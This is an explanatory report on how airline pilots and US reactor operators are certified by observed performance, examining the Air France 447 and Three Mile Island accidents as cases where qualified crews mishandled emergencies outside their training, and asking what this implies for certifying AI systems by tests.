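# When qualified crews meet emergencies outside their training: Air France 447, Three Mile Island and the limits of certification by behaviour

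## What does a pilot's or reactor operator's licence certify?

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators need a licence to work. A public authority grants it after examiners have watched the candidate perform a set of tasks, many of them simulated emergencies. The practice assumes that performance in the test is a guide to performance at work, and several accidents have put that assumption in doubt. In 1979, licensed operators at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania reduced the flow of cooling water to a reactor that already had too little. In 2009, a qualified crew held Air France flight 447 in a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, until the aircraft hit the Atlantic.

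Approval of this kind is behavioural certification, in which an authority approves a person or a system because it performed acceptably on a set of observed tasks, without proof or inspection of how it works inside. A driving test is an everyday example. An examiner watches a learner turn, stop and park on town roads in daylight, then signs a form. The following January, the learner drives over a mountain pass. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations of training or testing and those of operation. A slight shift, such as driving at dusk instead of noon, may do no harm. But if she skids on black ice, and neither her lessons nor her test included or represented a skid, then the skid is out of distribution for her and her licence is poor evidence of what she will do next.

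### How an airline pilot qualifies and stays qualified

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requires an airline captain to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of pilot's licence, and a type rating, the qualification to fly one aircraft type. One standard covers the practical test for both. The current edition, FAA-S-ACS-11A, has been in effect since 31 May 2024, according to the FAA's list of standards in force, *Airman Certification Standards*. *Appendix A to Part 61* of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the government's online text of its rules, makes the standard binding on candidates for the certificate. The FAA chooses the tasks with help from the industry. Its Airman Testing Branch wrote the 2019 edition "with the assistance of the aviation community", according to the FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type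 Rating for Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2019).

After qualifying, all pilots at US airlines must regularly complete further training and checks under Part 121 of the aviation regulations (the July 2026 text is in eCFR's *Part 121*). FAA-approved check pilots conduct the checks, as the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) explains. The main one is the proficiency check, a recurrent test, usually in a simulator, that keeps the qualification valid. Captains must have completed a proficiency check in the aircraft type they are to fly within the preceding twelve months, and either another check or an approved simulator course within the preceding six months, according to the rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*. Pilots also repeat their ground and flight training every year, though a proficiency check may replace the flight training,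 according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. They must also have flown within the preceding 90 days, under the rule in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*.

The regulations list the manoeuvres and procedures required in the check and mark those that the pilot may perform in a simulator or a simpler training device (the list is reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix F to Part 121*). Pilots can read the list beforehand and rehearse everything on it, so they arrive knowing that an engine will probably fail during a take-off, though not exactly when. Part 121 also lets an airline substitute an Advanced Qualification Program, for which the airline analyses its own pilots' work, draws up its own task list and submits the result for FAA approval. The crew of Air France 447 qualified under European rules, which have the same basic parts: licence, type rating, recurrent training and checks.

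### How a reactor operator qualifies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct them. Candidates must pass a written examination, a walk-through of the plant and a simulator test. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, whose twelfth revision dates from 2021, gives the details.

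The written paper has 75 multiple-choice questions, plus 25 more for senior operators, and an overall pass mark of 80 per cent. Twenty-six of the 75 cover emergencies and abnormal events, 37 cover plant systems, and the rest cover general rules and theory. In the walk-through, a new candidate performs 15 separate tasks, most of them in the control room or the simulator. For the simulator test, up to three candidates work as a crew through two or three scenarios, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. A typical scenario contains two to four abnormal events and one or two major transients, which are upsets, such as a loss of coolant or outside power, large enough to set off a protection system. It must also include at least two critical tasks, which are actions that the plant's safety depends on. Examiners therefore normally watch a new operator handle simulated trouble for at most about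 four and a half hours.

eCFR's *Operating tests*, a federal rule, requires the walk-through and simulator test together to cover a representative sample of 13 listed abilities, including recognising alarms and taking remedial action, running the heat-removal systems, and working as a member of the control-room team. The written paper samples a list of 14 items in the same way, as FindLaw's copy of the rule for that paper shows. The plant's owner may write, supervise and grade the written paper under NRC criteria, according to eCFR's *Implementation*, and may also draft the simulator scenarios. The NRC approves the drafts, and its examiners administer every walk-through and simulator test for a first licence.

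Whoever prepares the outline for the written exam must pick the topics at random from a catalogue of knowledge and abilities. The NRC describes a method with numbered tokens but also accepts a random-number generator. The emergency and abnormal section of the outline for boiling-water reactors has about 40 entries, from a loss of instrument air to the abandonment of the control room. The outline for pressurised-water reactors includes the kind of leak that the operators at Three Mile Island misread, one from the steam space of the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water.

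Candidates can therefore study the catalogue, but they don't know which items will be drawn from it. Plant staff may not tell them anything that would help them predict what the examination will or will not cover. Every simulator scenario must be new, or different enough from earlier ones that nobody recognises it, and at least two of its events must not have appeared in the plant's previous two examinations. These rules are a more serious attempt than the pilot's proficiency check to test something other than rehearsed responses.

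Even so, the candidates know that something is about to go wrong. The NRC warns scenario writers against long quiet spells because, in an examination, "the operators expect something to occur". Other instructions make the faults easier to recognise. The NRC tells writers to make sure that one fault does not fully hide the symptoms of another, and examiners do not misalign switches during a scenario. Faults with little or no warning are allowed, but the NRC considers them of little use for evaluation because they often leave the operators with nothing to do but watch. These rules are sensible for a fair examination, but they also remove some of what makes a real emergency hard.

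The scoring is strictly behavioural. A critical task needs a cue that starts it, feedback on whether the action is working, a possible route to success, and a standard that an examiner can measure. The NRC gives "understanding" as an example of a standard that does not qualify, because nobody can measure it objectively while a scenario runs. The law requires candidates to demonstrate that they understand what they do, but examiners have to infer this from their actions and, in the walk-through, from their answers to follow-up questions. The licence also has conditions that are not behavioural tests, such as medical fitness and a completed course of training.

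Licensed operators then enter a requalification programme, in which each must carry out or direct a list of control manipulations during the term of the licence, according to FindLaw's copy of that rule. When the NRC itself conducts a requalification examination, the operating part normally has five walk-through tasks and two scenarios of about an hour.

These rules may soon change. In May 2025 Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, and Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to finish by 23 November. The overhaul includes Part 55, which covers operators' licences. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) gave 22 April as the estimated date for a proposed text, while the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026)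 gave 5 June. A new Part 53, for advanced reactors, already provides for "generally licensed reactor operators" with their own training and examination programmes, as CustomsMobile's copy shows. The July 2026 text of the operating-test rule, which was last amended in 2001, still lists the 13 abilities.

A reactor operator's licence certifies that the holder reached a minimum standard on a sample of known tasks. Because the questions in the written exam are drawn at random from a catalogue, someone who answers 80 per cent of them correctly probably knows a similar share of the catalogue. The score does not support any such estimate for an event that the catalogue omits. The manoeuvres in a pilot's proficiency check are not drawn at random, and using them to predict how the pilot would handle any other situation depends on judging how similar the two are.

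### Three grades of novelty

Some emergencies lie further outside the test than others, and a fair reading of the accidents has to keep the degrees apart.

The mildest is a practised fault in changed conditions. The NRC gives an example when it explains how the same failure can count twice in one scenario. During a routine test, an auxiliary feedwater pump, which supplies the steam generators when the main supply is lost, trips because it is running too fast, so the crew shuts the system down. Later the steam generators actually run low, and the other pump trips in the same way. Now the crew has to reset the mechanism and get water flowing from the pump it took out of service earlier. The correct response is nearly the opposite of the first one, so a crew that had learned only to shut down a tripped pump would get the second case wrong.

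When an unpractised fault resembles a practised one, no rehearsed response fits exactly, so the crew has to rely on transfer, the use of a practised skill in a different situation. Much of the old response may still apply, but the crew may also recognise a familiar pattern in the instruments and treat the fault that usually causes it instead of the actual one. The NRC's new combinations of failures test transfer to some extent, within the limits of what the simulator can model.

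Some faults have no procedure, such as the loss of all hydraulic power in an airliner whose control surfaces depend on it. The crew must work out a response from what they understand of the machine. A licensing examination probably could not grade this. The NRC requires the writer of a scenario to list the expected actions for each event in advance, which more or less amounts to writing a procedure.

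The borders between these grades are not sharp. A crew can follow a symptom-based procedure by responding to the state of the plant or aircraft without first identifying the cause, so the procedure can cover faults that nobody listed. A crew may also have written procedures it has never practised. Novelty depends on the crew's history as well as on the machine, so the same emergency may belong to different grades for different crews.

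### The argument from the accidents

This report examines the argument that success in behavioural tests is weak evidence of how people or AI systems will act in unforeseen conditions. The argument is based on cases in which fully qualified crews mishandled emergencies that differed from anything in their training and tests.

What a licence certifies matters because of a proposal that society should trust AI systems as it trusts licensed professionals, based on how they perform in examinations. The proposal is attractive because no one can yet prove from the inside of a large neural network how it will act in every case. No one inspects a pilot's brain before handing over an aircraft with 200 passengers either, and if examinations work tolerably well for people, something similar might work for machines.

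The accidents cast doubt on the human half of that comparison. If the licence did not reveal how trained adults would act in a strange emergency, an equivalent certificate would seem to be even weaker evidence about a system that lacks a pilot's body, upbringing and fear of dying. But a list of accidents leaves out the crews who met something equally strange and landed safely, and without some idea of how many there were, nobody can say how useful the licence was.

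## What happened on Air France 447, and what had the crew been tested on?

All three pilots of Air France flight 447 had practised for the fault that began the accident, a loss of reliable speed readings, in a simulator exercise where it occurred just after take-off and no alarms sounded. On flight 447 it happened at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night, amid a burst of alarms and error messages. The main source for both the flight and the training is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), the French authority that investigates air accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame. The BEA worked largely from the aircraft's two recorders, which a search team recovered from a depth of about 3,900 metres in May 2011.

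### Speed probes, stall and alternate law

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that take in the oncoming air. Computers compare the pressure in the tube with the pressure of the surrounding air, and the greater the difference, the faster the aircraft is flying. The Airbus A330 has three probes and calculates a speed from each. Electric heaters keep them clear of ice, but at high altitude a dense cloud of ice crystals can overwhelm the heating and clog the tubes from the inside, usually for a minute or two. The pressure in the tube then drops, and the speed reading falls sharply. In BEA's worked example, an A330 flying at 272 knots shows 97 knots, and its altimeter reads about 300 feet too low. Pilots call it unreliable airspeed when the cockpit speed readings are wrong or disagree.

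Pilots use speed to stay clear of a stall. The A330's instruments do not display the angle of attack, which is the wing's angle to the air, but a slower aircraft needs a steeper angle to hold its height, so falling speed is the usual sign that a stall is approaching. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the normal angle is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning, which corresponds to a loss of about 40 knots. To recover from a stall, the pilot has to lower the nose, even though the aircraft is already losing height.

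The A330 usually flies in normal law, a mode in which computers work out how far to move the control surfaces when the pilot moves the side-stick. They keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Normal law depends on believable speed readings. When the readings disagree too much or fall too suddenly, the controls switch to alternate law, a degraded mode without automatic stall protection. In the version that took effect on flight 447, the stick also controls roll differently, moving the surfaces on the wings directly instead of commanding a rate of roll.

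The crew still have a stall warning in alternate law, a synthetic voice that repeats "stall" followed by a chirping sound. The warning stays silent whenever all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, which mattered greatly on this flight. The angle sensors need a good flow of air, so the designers made the system treat their values as invalid in that condition. This prevents false alarms at speeds where an airliner is normally on the ground.

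### From the disconnection to the impact

The aircraft left Rio de Janeiro on the evening of 31 May with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The flight was too long for two pilots under the rules on working hours, so a second copilot was on board to let the pilots take turns resting. At about 2:00 (all times are UTC) the captain handed over to the two copilots and went to rest. The aircraft was about to cross the belt of storms near the equator. The less experienced copilot, in the right-hand seat, was handling the controls as the pilot flying. He had been uneasy about the turbulence ahead and wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. At about 2:08 the copilots turned slightly left, slowed a little and switched on the engine de-icing.

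At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control soon followed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right in light turbulence, and he corrected it by moving the stick more or less from one stop to the other. He also pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for a second or less. At 2:10:16 his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and noted the change to alternate law.

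Within about ten seconds the nose had risen from a cruising attitude of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The colleague read out messages from the central warning display in no clear order. Then he noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying pushed the nose down somewhat, which slowed the climb but did not stop it. The left-hand speed display became correct again at about 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of false readings. It showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb.

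At 2:10:51 the stall warning began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Over the next minute the horizontal tail surface moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed for the rest of the flight. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The other copilot was calling for the captain. At 2:11:37 this copilot took over the controls, but the pilot flying took them back almost at once without saying so.

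The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up and its engines close to full power. In this attitude the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the angle-of-attack readings became invalid, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall.

About half a minute later the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the sensor values became valid again, and the warning returned. It restarted ten times after 2:11:45. On at least two of those occasions he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which made the values invalid and silenced the warning. Anyone who trusted the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall. BEA thinks this confusion came too late to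 decide the outcome, because by 2:12 only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

Just before 2:14 both copilots were moving their side-sticks at the same time. The ground-proximity alarm sounded at 2:14:17. The recordings end at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with the nose 16 degrees up and the aircraft descending at 10,912 feet a minute.

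BEA also simulated what the aircraft would have done if the pilot flying had left the controls alone. The simulation covers 2:10:00 to 2:10:54, after which the real aircraft was outside the range of the model, which was based on flight tests. In the simulation, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The pilot's inputs therefore caused the climb, apart from small effects of the turbulence.

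The crew still had to act. Somebody had to level the wings, and the thrust had locked at a setting too low for level flight. The BEA notes that in alternate law, an A330 without enough thrust will eventually stall even if nobody touches the stick. But the first minute called for only modest corrections, and the crew's response was far more dangerous than the fault itself.

### What the three pilots were qualified to do

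The captain was 58 and had 10,988 flying hours, 1,747 of them on the type. The copilot in the left-hand seat was 37 and had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on the type. He also held a management post in the airline's operations centre. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on the type. All three had valid medical certificates, A330 ratings and qualifications for the ocean route. The left-seat copilot had not landed an A330 since 9 March, so he had flown the outward leg to Rio to regain the recent experience his rating required.

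The crew's checks were also recent. The captain had passed one on 23 April 2009, less than six weeks before the accident. The pilot flying had passed his latest on 3 February, the day after his simulator exercise in unreliable airspeed. Air France did not approve pilots automatically. In January 2007, an examiner judged the captain unfit after a test flight during his A330 training, and he passed only after another month of training.

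They had much less training for a stall. The two copilots had covered it in basic training and then in one or two simulator sessions for their first Airbus rating, on the smaller A320, in 1998 and 2004. Those sessions were set at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees expected the warning and had prepared their response. Their later ratings on the A340 and A330 dealt only with the differences from types they already flew, and recurrent training did not cover stalls again. The captain's training was somewhat better, since his course on the older Airbus A300 had included a stall from level flight at 33,000 feet.

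Air France also assessed how well pilots worked together, but under the regulations poor teamwork could fail a trainee only if it led to a major technical or operational problem. No course prepared two copilots to run the cockpit without a captain. On this flight the captain had implicitly made the copilot at the controls his deputy, although the other copilot had more than twice the experience. Once the trouble began, the more experienced copilot in effect took charge, without either of them saying so.

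Inspections by the French authorities were unlikely to uncover such weaknesses. Inspectors observed about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year, and BEA remarks that even in an unannounced inspection, crews know what the inspector wants to see and generally manage to provide it. The inspections had led to no specific comments on the airline. An internal Air France review in 2006 was much less reassuring. It examined two decades of actual accidents and incidents and concluded that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills and that crews often misjudged their situation when systems failed. The review doesn't show whether these three pilots had those weaknesses, but it found a problem that the official inspections had missed.

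### How the exercise differed from the accident

Each pilot had done the unreliable-airspeed exercise once on the A330: the captain on 12 March 2008, the left-seat copilot on 6 December 2008 and the pilot flying on 2 February 2009. BEA found no other such session for any of them on an A330 or A340 simulator, though the captain had done a similar exercise on the A320 in 1997. By coincidence, the simulated flight was taking off from Rio.

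In the exercise, pilots practised an emergency manoeuvre made up of memory items, which are the first actions of a procedure and must be known by heart. The crew disconnect the automatic systems and set a fixed nose angle and thrust for the phase of flight. If both are right, the aircraft flies safely whatever the speed display shows.

| | Simulator exercise | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
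| Flight controls | Normal law throughout | Alternate law almost at once |
| Messages | None, as some Air France pilots recalled | Many, none of which identified the speed fault |
| Alarms | None | Autopilot disconnection, altitude alert, stall warning |
| Crew's expectations | Briefed on the fault beforehand | No notice |

Air France and Airbus told BEA that crews cannot practise a procedure in every phase of flight, so the airline chose the case it considered most critical, close to the ground with the flaps and landing gear changing position. The reasoning is sensible, because a crew at low altitude has little time and no height to spare. Air France also regarded the scenario as representative of the main difficulties in the other phases of flight. It had added the exercise in 2007 after rainwater blocked probes on its A320s.

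This turned out to be wrong in cruise. The crew noticed within about ten seconds that something had happened to the speeds, and both copilots said so, but they did not call for the procedure. BEA attributes this partly to the difference in symptoms, particularly the many messages that appeared in the accident but not in the exercise. The briefing booklet for the exercise had told pilots that, other than in exceptional circumstances, the warning display would show a failure or a false reading. On flight 447 the display filled with messages about the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but never showed the cause.

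The wording of the airline's rule made the link harder to see. Air France reserved the emergency manoeuvre for cases in which the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, a phrase pilots generally associated with the risk of hitting high ground. Practising the manoeuvre just after take-off could only strengthen that association. A second, slower procedure covered the other cases, but it included no reminder to disconnect the automatic systems. Airbus had told Air France in 2008 that the manoeuvre's memory items applied only when safety was at risk, and that it was not at risk in cruise. Other crews who had met the fault in cruise had not performed the manoeuvre either.

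Parts of the low-altitude training may have done harm. Pilots learned to respond to a stall warning at take-off with full thrust and a nose angle of 12.5 degrees. BEA suspects that the pilot flying remembered this figure and kept to it, but forgot that it belonged to another phase of flight. His actions after 2:10:51 are consistent with this, since he selected full thrust, checked aloud that he had done so, and kept the nose high. At 37,500 feet the engines had too little spare power for this to work, and only a descent would have restored the speed.

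For the crew of flight 447, the emergency was closer to an unpractised fault that resembled a practised one, although formally it was a practised fault in changed conditions, the mildest of the three grades of novelty. The exercise tested whether pilots could carry out the manoeuvre once they knew it was needed. The hard part in the accident was realising that it was needed, which an exercise with a briefing beforehand barely tests.

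In November 2008, the airline sent its pilots a note on six cases of lost speed readings in cruise, describing the messages and alarms. The note did not repeat the procedure for such cases or the conditions for using it. In the recorded conversation before the autopilot disconnected, the crew talked about turbulence and temperature but not about ice in the probes.

### Individual error, training or design?

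BEA describes the accident as a succession of six events, starting with inconsistent speed readings. The other five concern the crew, who made control inputs that upset the flight path, failed to connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure, corrected the climb late and insufficiently, failed to recognise the approaching stall, and failed to diagnose the stall itself. To explain what went wrong, BEA set up a working group that included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science. One question the group tried to answer was whether another crew would have reacted the same way in the same situation.

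For much of the first minute their answer was probably yes. Any crew would naturally have been surprised by the disconnection. The abrupt first pull on the stick was fairly easy to understand, because the pilot was startled, had no practice in flying by hand at that height, and had just seen his instruments show a false loss of about 300 feet. BEA thought other crews might also fail to react to the first, brief stall warnings, because almost all the crews who had heard the warning in similar incidents took it to be irrelevant.

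Why he kept pulling is much harder to explain. BEA ruled out a badly adjusted seat and listed several possibilities without choosing between them, including that he was half-consciously trying to make the climb he had wanted earlier, or that he was too overloaded to attend to the aircraft's pitch. Later he may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The recorders captured what he did and said, but what he was thinking can only be inferred. If individual error played a distinct part in this accident, it was in his continued pulling and his colleague's failure to make sure that the nose came down.

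Training is a good explanation for the missed procedure, and it may also help explain the belief that the aircraft was flying too fast. Theory courses gave equal weight to the dangers of flying too fast and too slowly, although modern airliners are far less vulnerable to excessive speed, and pilots never experienced a serious overspeed in training. Some pilots also mistook the shaking that precedes a stall for a sign of high speed. Air France's manual devoted 38 pages to the physics of high-altitude flight, but BEA thought the climb probably showed that the crew had not fully absorbed this material.

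The cockpit's design made several of these errors more likely. The flight-control computers had a monitoring function intended to detect the blockage of several probes. It worked, but the crew received no message about what it had detected. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The two side-sticks do not move together, so one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his. The altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, so the crew were already hearing an alarm when the more important one began.

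The flight director, a pair of green crossbars on the main display that shows the pilot where to point the aircraft, probably did more damage. The bars vanished when the speeds became inconsistent but came back automatically whenever two speeds agreed, whereas the autopilot would have returned only if somebody had pressed a button. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 the bars were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so they indicated nose-up throughout most of the stall warning. The average pitch of the pilot flying stayed close to the bar and slightly above it, and BEA considers it likely that he was trying to follow it. The crew missed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which has them switch the flight directors off for this reason.

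Both training and design relied on what BEA calls the safety model, the set of assumptions about what crews will do when something fails. The model assumed that the stall warning is intrusive enough to make a crew abandon a mistaken idea of their situation, and that they will react correctly within seconds. It also assumed that pilots can still recognise an approaching stall and recall the right actions, although they might meet one only a few times in a career. Nobody had a method for checking such assumptions. Regulators certify an aircraft on the understanding that an ordinary crew with suitable training can handle its failures, but BEA found no defined way to establish whether a training programme is suitable.

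No single explanation of the accident is enough. The simulation shows that the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude without the pilot's inputs, so technical failure alone cannot explain it. But most of the crew's errors before the stall were either typical of other crews or predictable from the training, so the crew were not simply three unusually poor pilots. The training matters most for judging the value of their licences. The checks had correctly established that these pilots could perform the tasks on the list. The airline and the authorities then relied on that result in a situation where the crew first had to recognise, without help from the warning display, which item on the list applied.

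### The court rulings

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It accepted that errors had occurred but found no certain causal link between them and the crash, according to 24.hu's *Ítéletet hoztak a 228 ember, köztük 5 magyar halálával járó Air France-katasztrófa* (2026). The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial, but after the eight-week appeal trial in late 2025 they asked for a conviction.

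On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reported that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this view, the companies' failings still led to the deaths because they helped cause the pilots' errors. The court faulted Air France for not training its pilots to deal with iced probes and not informing them adequately. It found that Airbus had underestimated the probe failures and failed to alert airlines urgently, according to Thestival's *Καταδίκη σε δεύτερο βαθμό των Air France και Airbus*. Both companies deny this.

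BEA's account of the months before the crash partly supports the court's reasoning. Air France reported the first failures on its long-haul fleet to Airbus in July 2008 and repeatedly asked for a remedy. Airbus first replied that a newer probe was unlikely to perform better in ice crystals, and changed its assessment only in April 2009. Air France then decided to replace every probe in the fleet. The first batch arrived six days before the accident, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old probes. An Associated Press investigation, *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), dates Airbus's knowledge of problems with this type of probe to at least 2002. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had also relied on the procedure to contain the risk, and none of them examined why crews kept failing to use it.

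As a description of what made the aircraft climb and stall, the words "solely and entirely responsible" are still hard to reconcile with the simulation. They make more sense as a judgement about who could have prevented the situation. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* noted the wide gap between the BEA's emphasis on the pilots and the court's longer chain of causes, and quoted analysts who did not expect the verdict to change regulators' view of the accident. The French airline pilots' union welcomed the verdict and told the Associated Press that blaming the pilots alone would be unacceptable.

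Both companies said they would appeal the conviction to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a second full retrial is possible if that court finds fault with the verdict.

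## Why did licensed operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water?

The operators at Three Mile Island followed a rule they knew well in a situation where it was wrong, whereas the crew of Air France 447 failed to use a procedure they had practised. Early on 28 March 1979, water was escaping from the Unit 2 reactor's cooling system through a valve that had stuck open. A gauge in the control room seemed to show that the system was filling up, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. About two hours later the top of the reactor core was dry.

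Two inquiries looked closely at why these operators made the mistake. President Carter appointed a commission of twelve under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, which reported in October 1979. The NRC also wanted its own inquiry, but it had licensed both the plant and its operators, and it saw that its staff might have a conflict of interest. In June 1979 it hired Rogovin, Stern & Huge, a law firm with no previous involvement in nuclear energy, and guaranteed its independence. The firm's report, usually called the Rogovin report after its director, Mitchell Rogovin, came out in January 1980.

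### What the water gauge measured

A pressurised-water reactor keeps the water around its fuel under such high pressure that it stays liquid at about 300 degrees Celsius. Pumps drive this water, the coolant, through the core, where the uranium fuel heats it. The coolant then flows to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to make steam that drives the turbine. If the coolant loses too much pressure, it boils too, and steam removes heat from the fuel far less effectively than water does. The fuel can still overheat after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive by-products in it keep giving off heat, at first about 6 per cent of the reactor's full output.

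The pressuriser is a tall tank that controls the coolant's pressure. A pipe at the bottom joins it to the coolant loop. Water fills the lower part of the tank, and a cushion of steam above it absorbs small changes in the coolant's volume. A relief valve at the top lets out steam if the pressure climbs too high. If that valve sticks open, operators can close a second valve, the block valve, in the relief valve's pipe. If the pressure falls too low, the high-pressure injection pumps start automatically and force water into the loop.

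No instrument at Three Mile Island measured the water level in the reactor vessel. The operators judged the amount of coolant from the level in the pressuriser, which works as long as the only steam in the system is the cushion at the top of that tank. This method fails if the leak is also at the top of the tank. Steam escapes through the open valve and the pressure drops. Water elsewhere in the loop then starts to boil, and the new steam pushes water into the pressuriser. The gauge can therefore show a rising level while the system as a whole is losing water.

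### The first three hours

Four licensed men were on shift: William Zewe, the supervisor, Fred Scheimann, the foreman, and two control-room operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. All four had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme. Workers had spent much of the night trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. At 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 per cent power, the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because of this work, and the turbine shut down at once. The coolant had lost its usual way of getting rid of heat, so its pressure rose, and after three seconds the relief valve opened. Five seconds later the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Up to this point the automatic systems had handled an ordinary upset as designed.

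At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the power that held it open, but the valve stuck. A light on the control panel went out. Plant staff had added this light after an earlier incident at the same reactor, and it showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open, not whether it had moved. The operators saw that the light was off and assumed that the valve had closed.

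Meanwhile, the backup feedwater pumps had started, but no water was reaching the steam generators because somebody had left the valves in both lines shut, probably after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were shut. An operator noticed after eight minutes and opened them. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it gave the crew another problem to deal with at a critical time.

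Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure started the high-pressure injection pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The water level in the pressuriser was already rising. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the Kemeny Commission that the rising level had convinced him the injection was excessive and they were "soon going to have a solid system". Operators call the system solid when water fills all of it, including the space where the steam cushion should be. To lower the level further, the crew also drained coolant through the line that normally removes small surpluses. The coolant was starting to boil within about a minute of the cut in injection.

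Several other instruments showed signs of a leak. The pressure stayed low, which should not happen in an overfull system. The pipe beyond the relief valve reached 285 degrees Fahrenheit (about 140 Celsius), and a plant emergency procedure gave 200 degrees as the sign of an open valve. But the operators were used to a slight leak that often kept the pipe close to 200 degrees, so Zewe discounted the reading. After about a quarter of an hour, the tank that collected the escaping steam burst its safety disc. The gauges for that tank were on a panel behind the main control boards, out of sight of anyone at the controls. More than a hundred alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and Faust later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

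George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. He testified that he had never seen the pressuriser level so high while the pressure was so low. In his experience the two had always moved together.

By then the pumps that circulated the coolant were shaking because they were moving a mixture of steam and water. The operators feared the pumps would break, so they stopped two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. Even the mixture had been carrying away enough heat to protect the fuel. Once it stopped flowing, steam collected above the water and the core began to uncover. At 6:22 somebody finally closed the block valve. The Kemeny Commission heard conflicting accounts of why. In one, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. Frederick also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

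The relief valve was open for two hours and 22 minutes, and the operators did not restore strong injection of cooling water for almost another hour. The system lost about 32,000 gallons of it in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of its capacity. Engineers who examined the inside of the reactor vessel in the 1980s found that about half of the core had melted. The vessel held, and little radiation escaped.

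The Kemeny Commission judged that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. Similarly, in BEA's simulation of Air France 447, the aircraft stayed near its altitude without the pilot's inputs. The case is even clearer at Three Mile Island, where the crew overrode an automatic response that was already correct.

### What the operators had learned

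The rule against going solid exists because water hardly compresses. Without a steam cushion, a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure, which might damage the pipes or force the safety valves open. Operators learned to keep the water level in the pressuriser within limits, and they did so every day. The procedure for a loss of coolant led them to expect the level and the pressure to fall together, but on 28 March the pressure fell and the level rose. The crew recognised half of the pattern for a leak and what looked like the whole pattern for overfilling, so they responded as they had practised for overfilling. This made the actual fault, which they had not practised for, worse.

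The Kemeny Commission called the written procedures for this kind of event very confusing, and thought that an operator could read them as instructions to do what the crew did. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the men ignored clear orders. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which designed the reactor, provided part of the operators' training on its own simulator, but the exercises did not prepare them for accidents with several failures at once. Before the accident, the simulator could not even make the pressuriser level rise while the coolant pressure dropped, as happened at Three Mile Island. In every session, operators would have seen the two readings move together, as Kunder had in the real plant.

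The licensing examinations did not reveal the gap either. Candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's written examinations and operating tests. The commission reported this for the plant's candidates as a group, not for the four men on shift, but it still makes it hard to blame the accident on unusually weak operators whom a stricter examiner would have failed. The commission also found that the training programme met the NRC's standard but was inadequate for responding to the accident.

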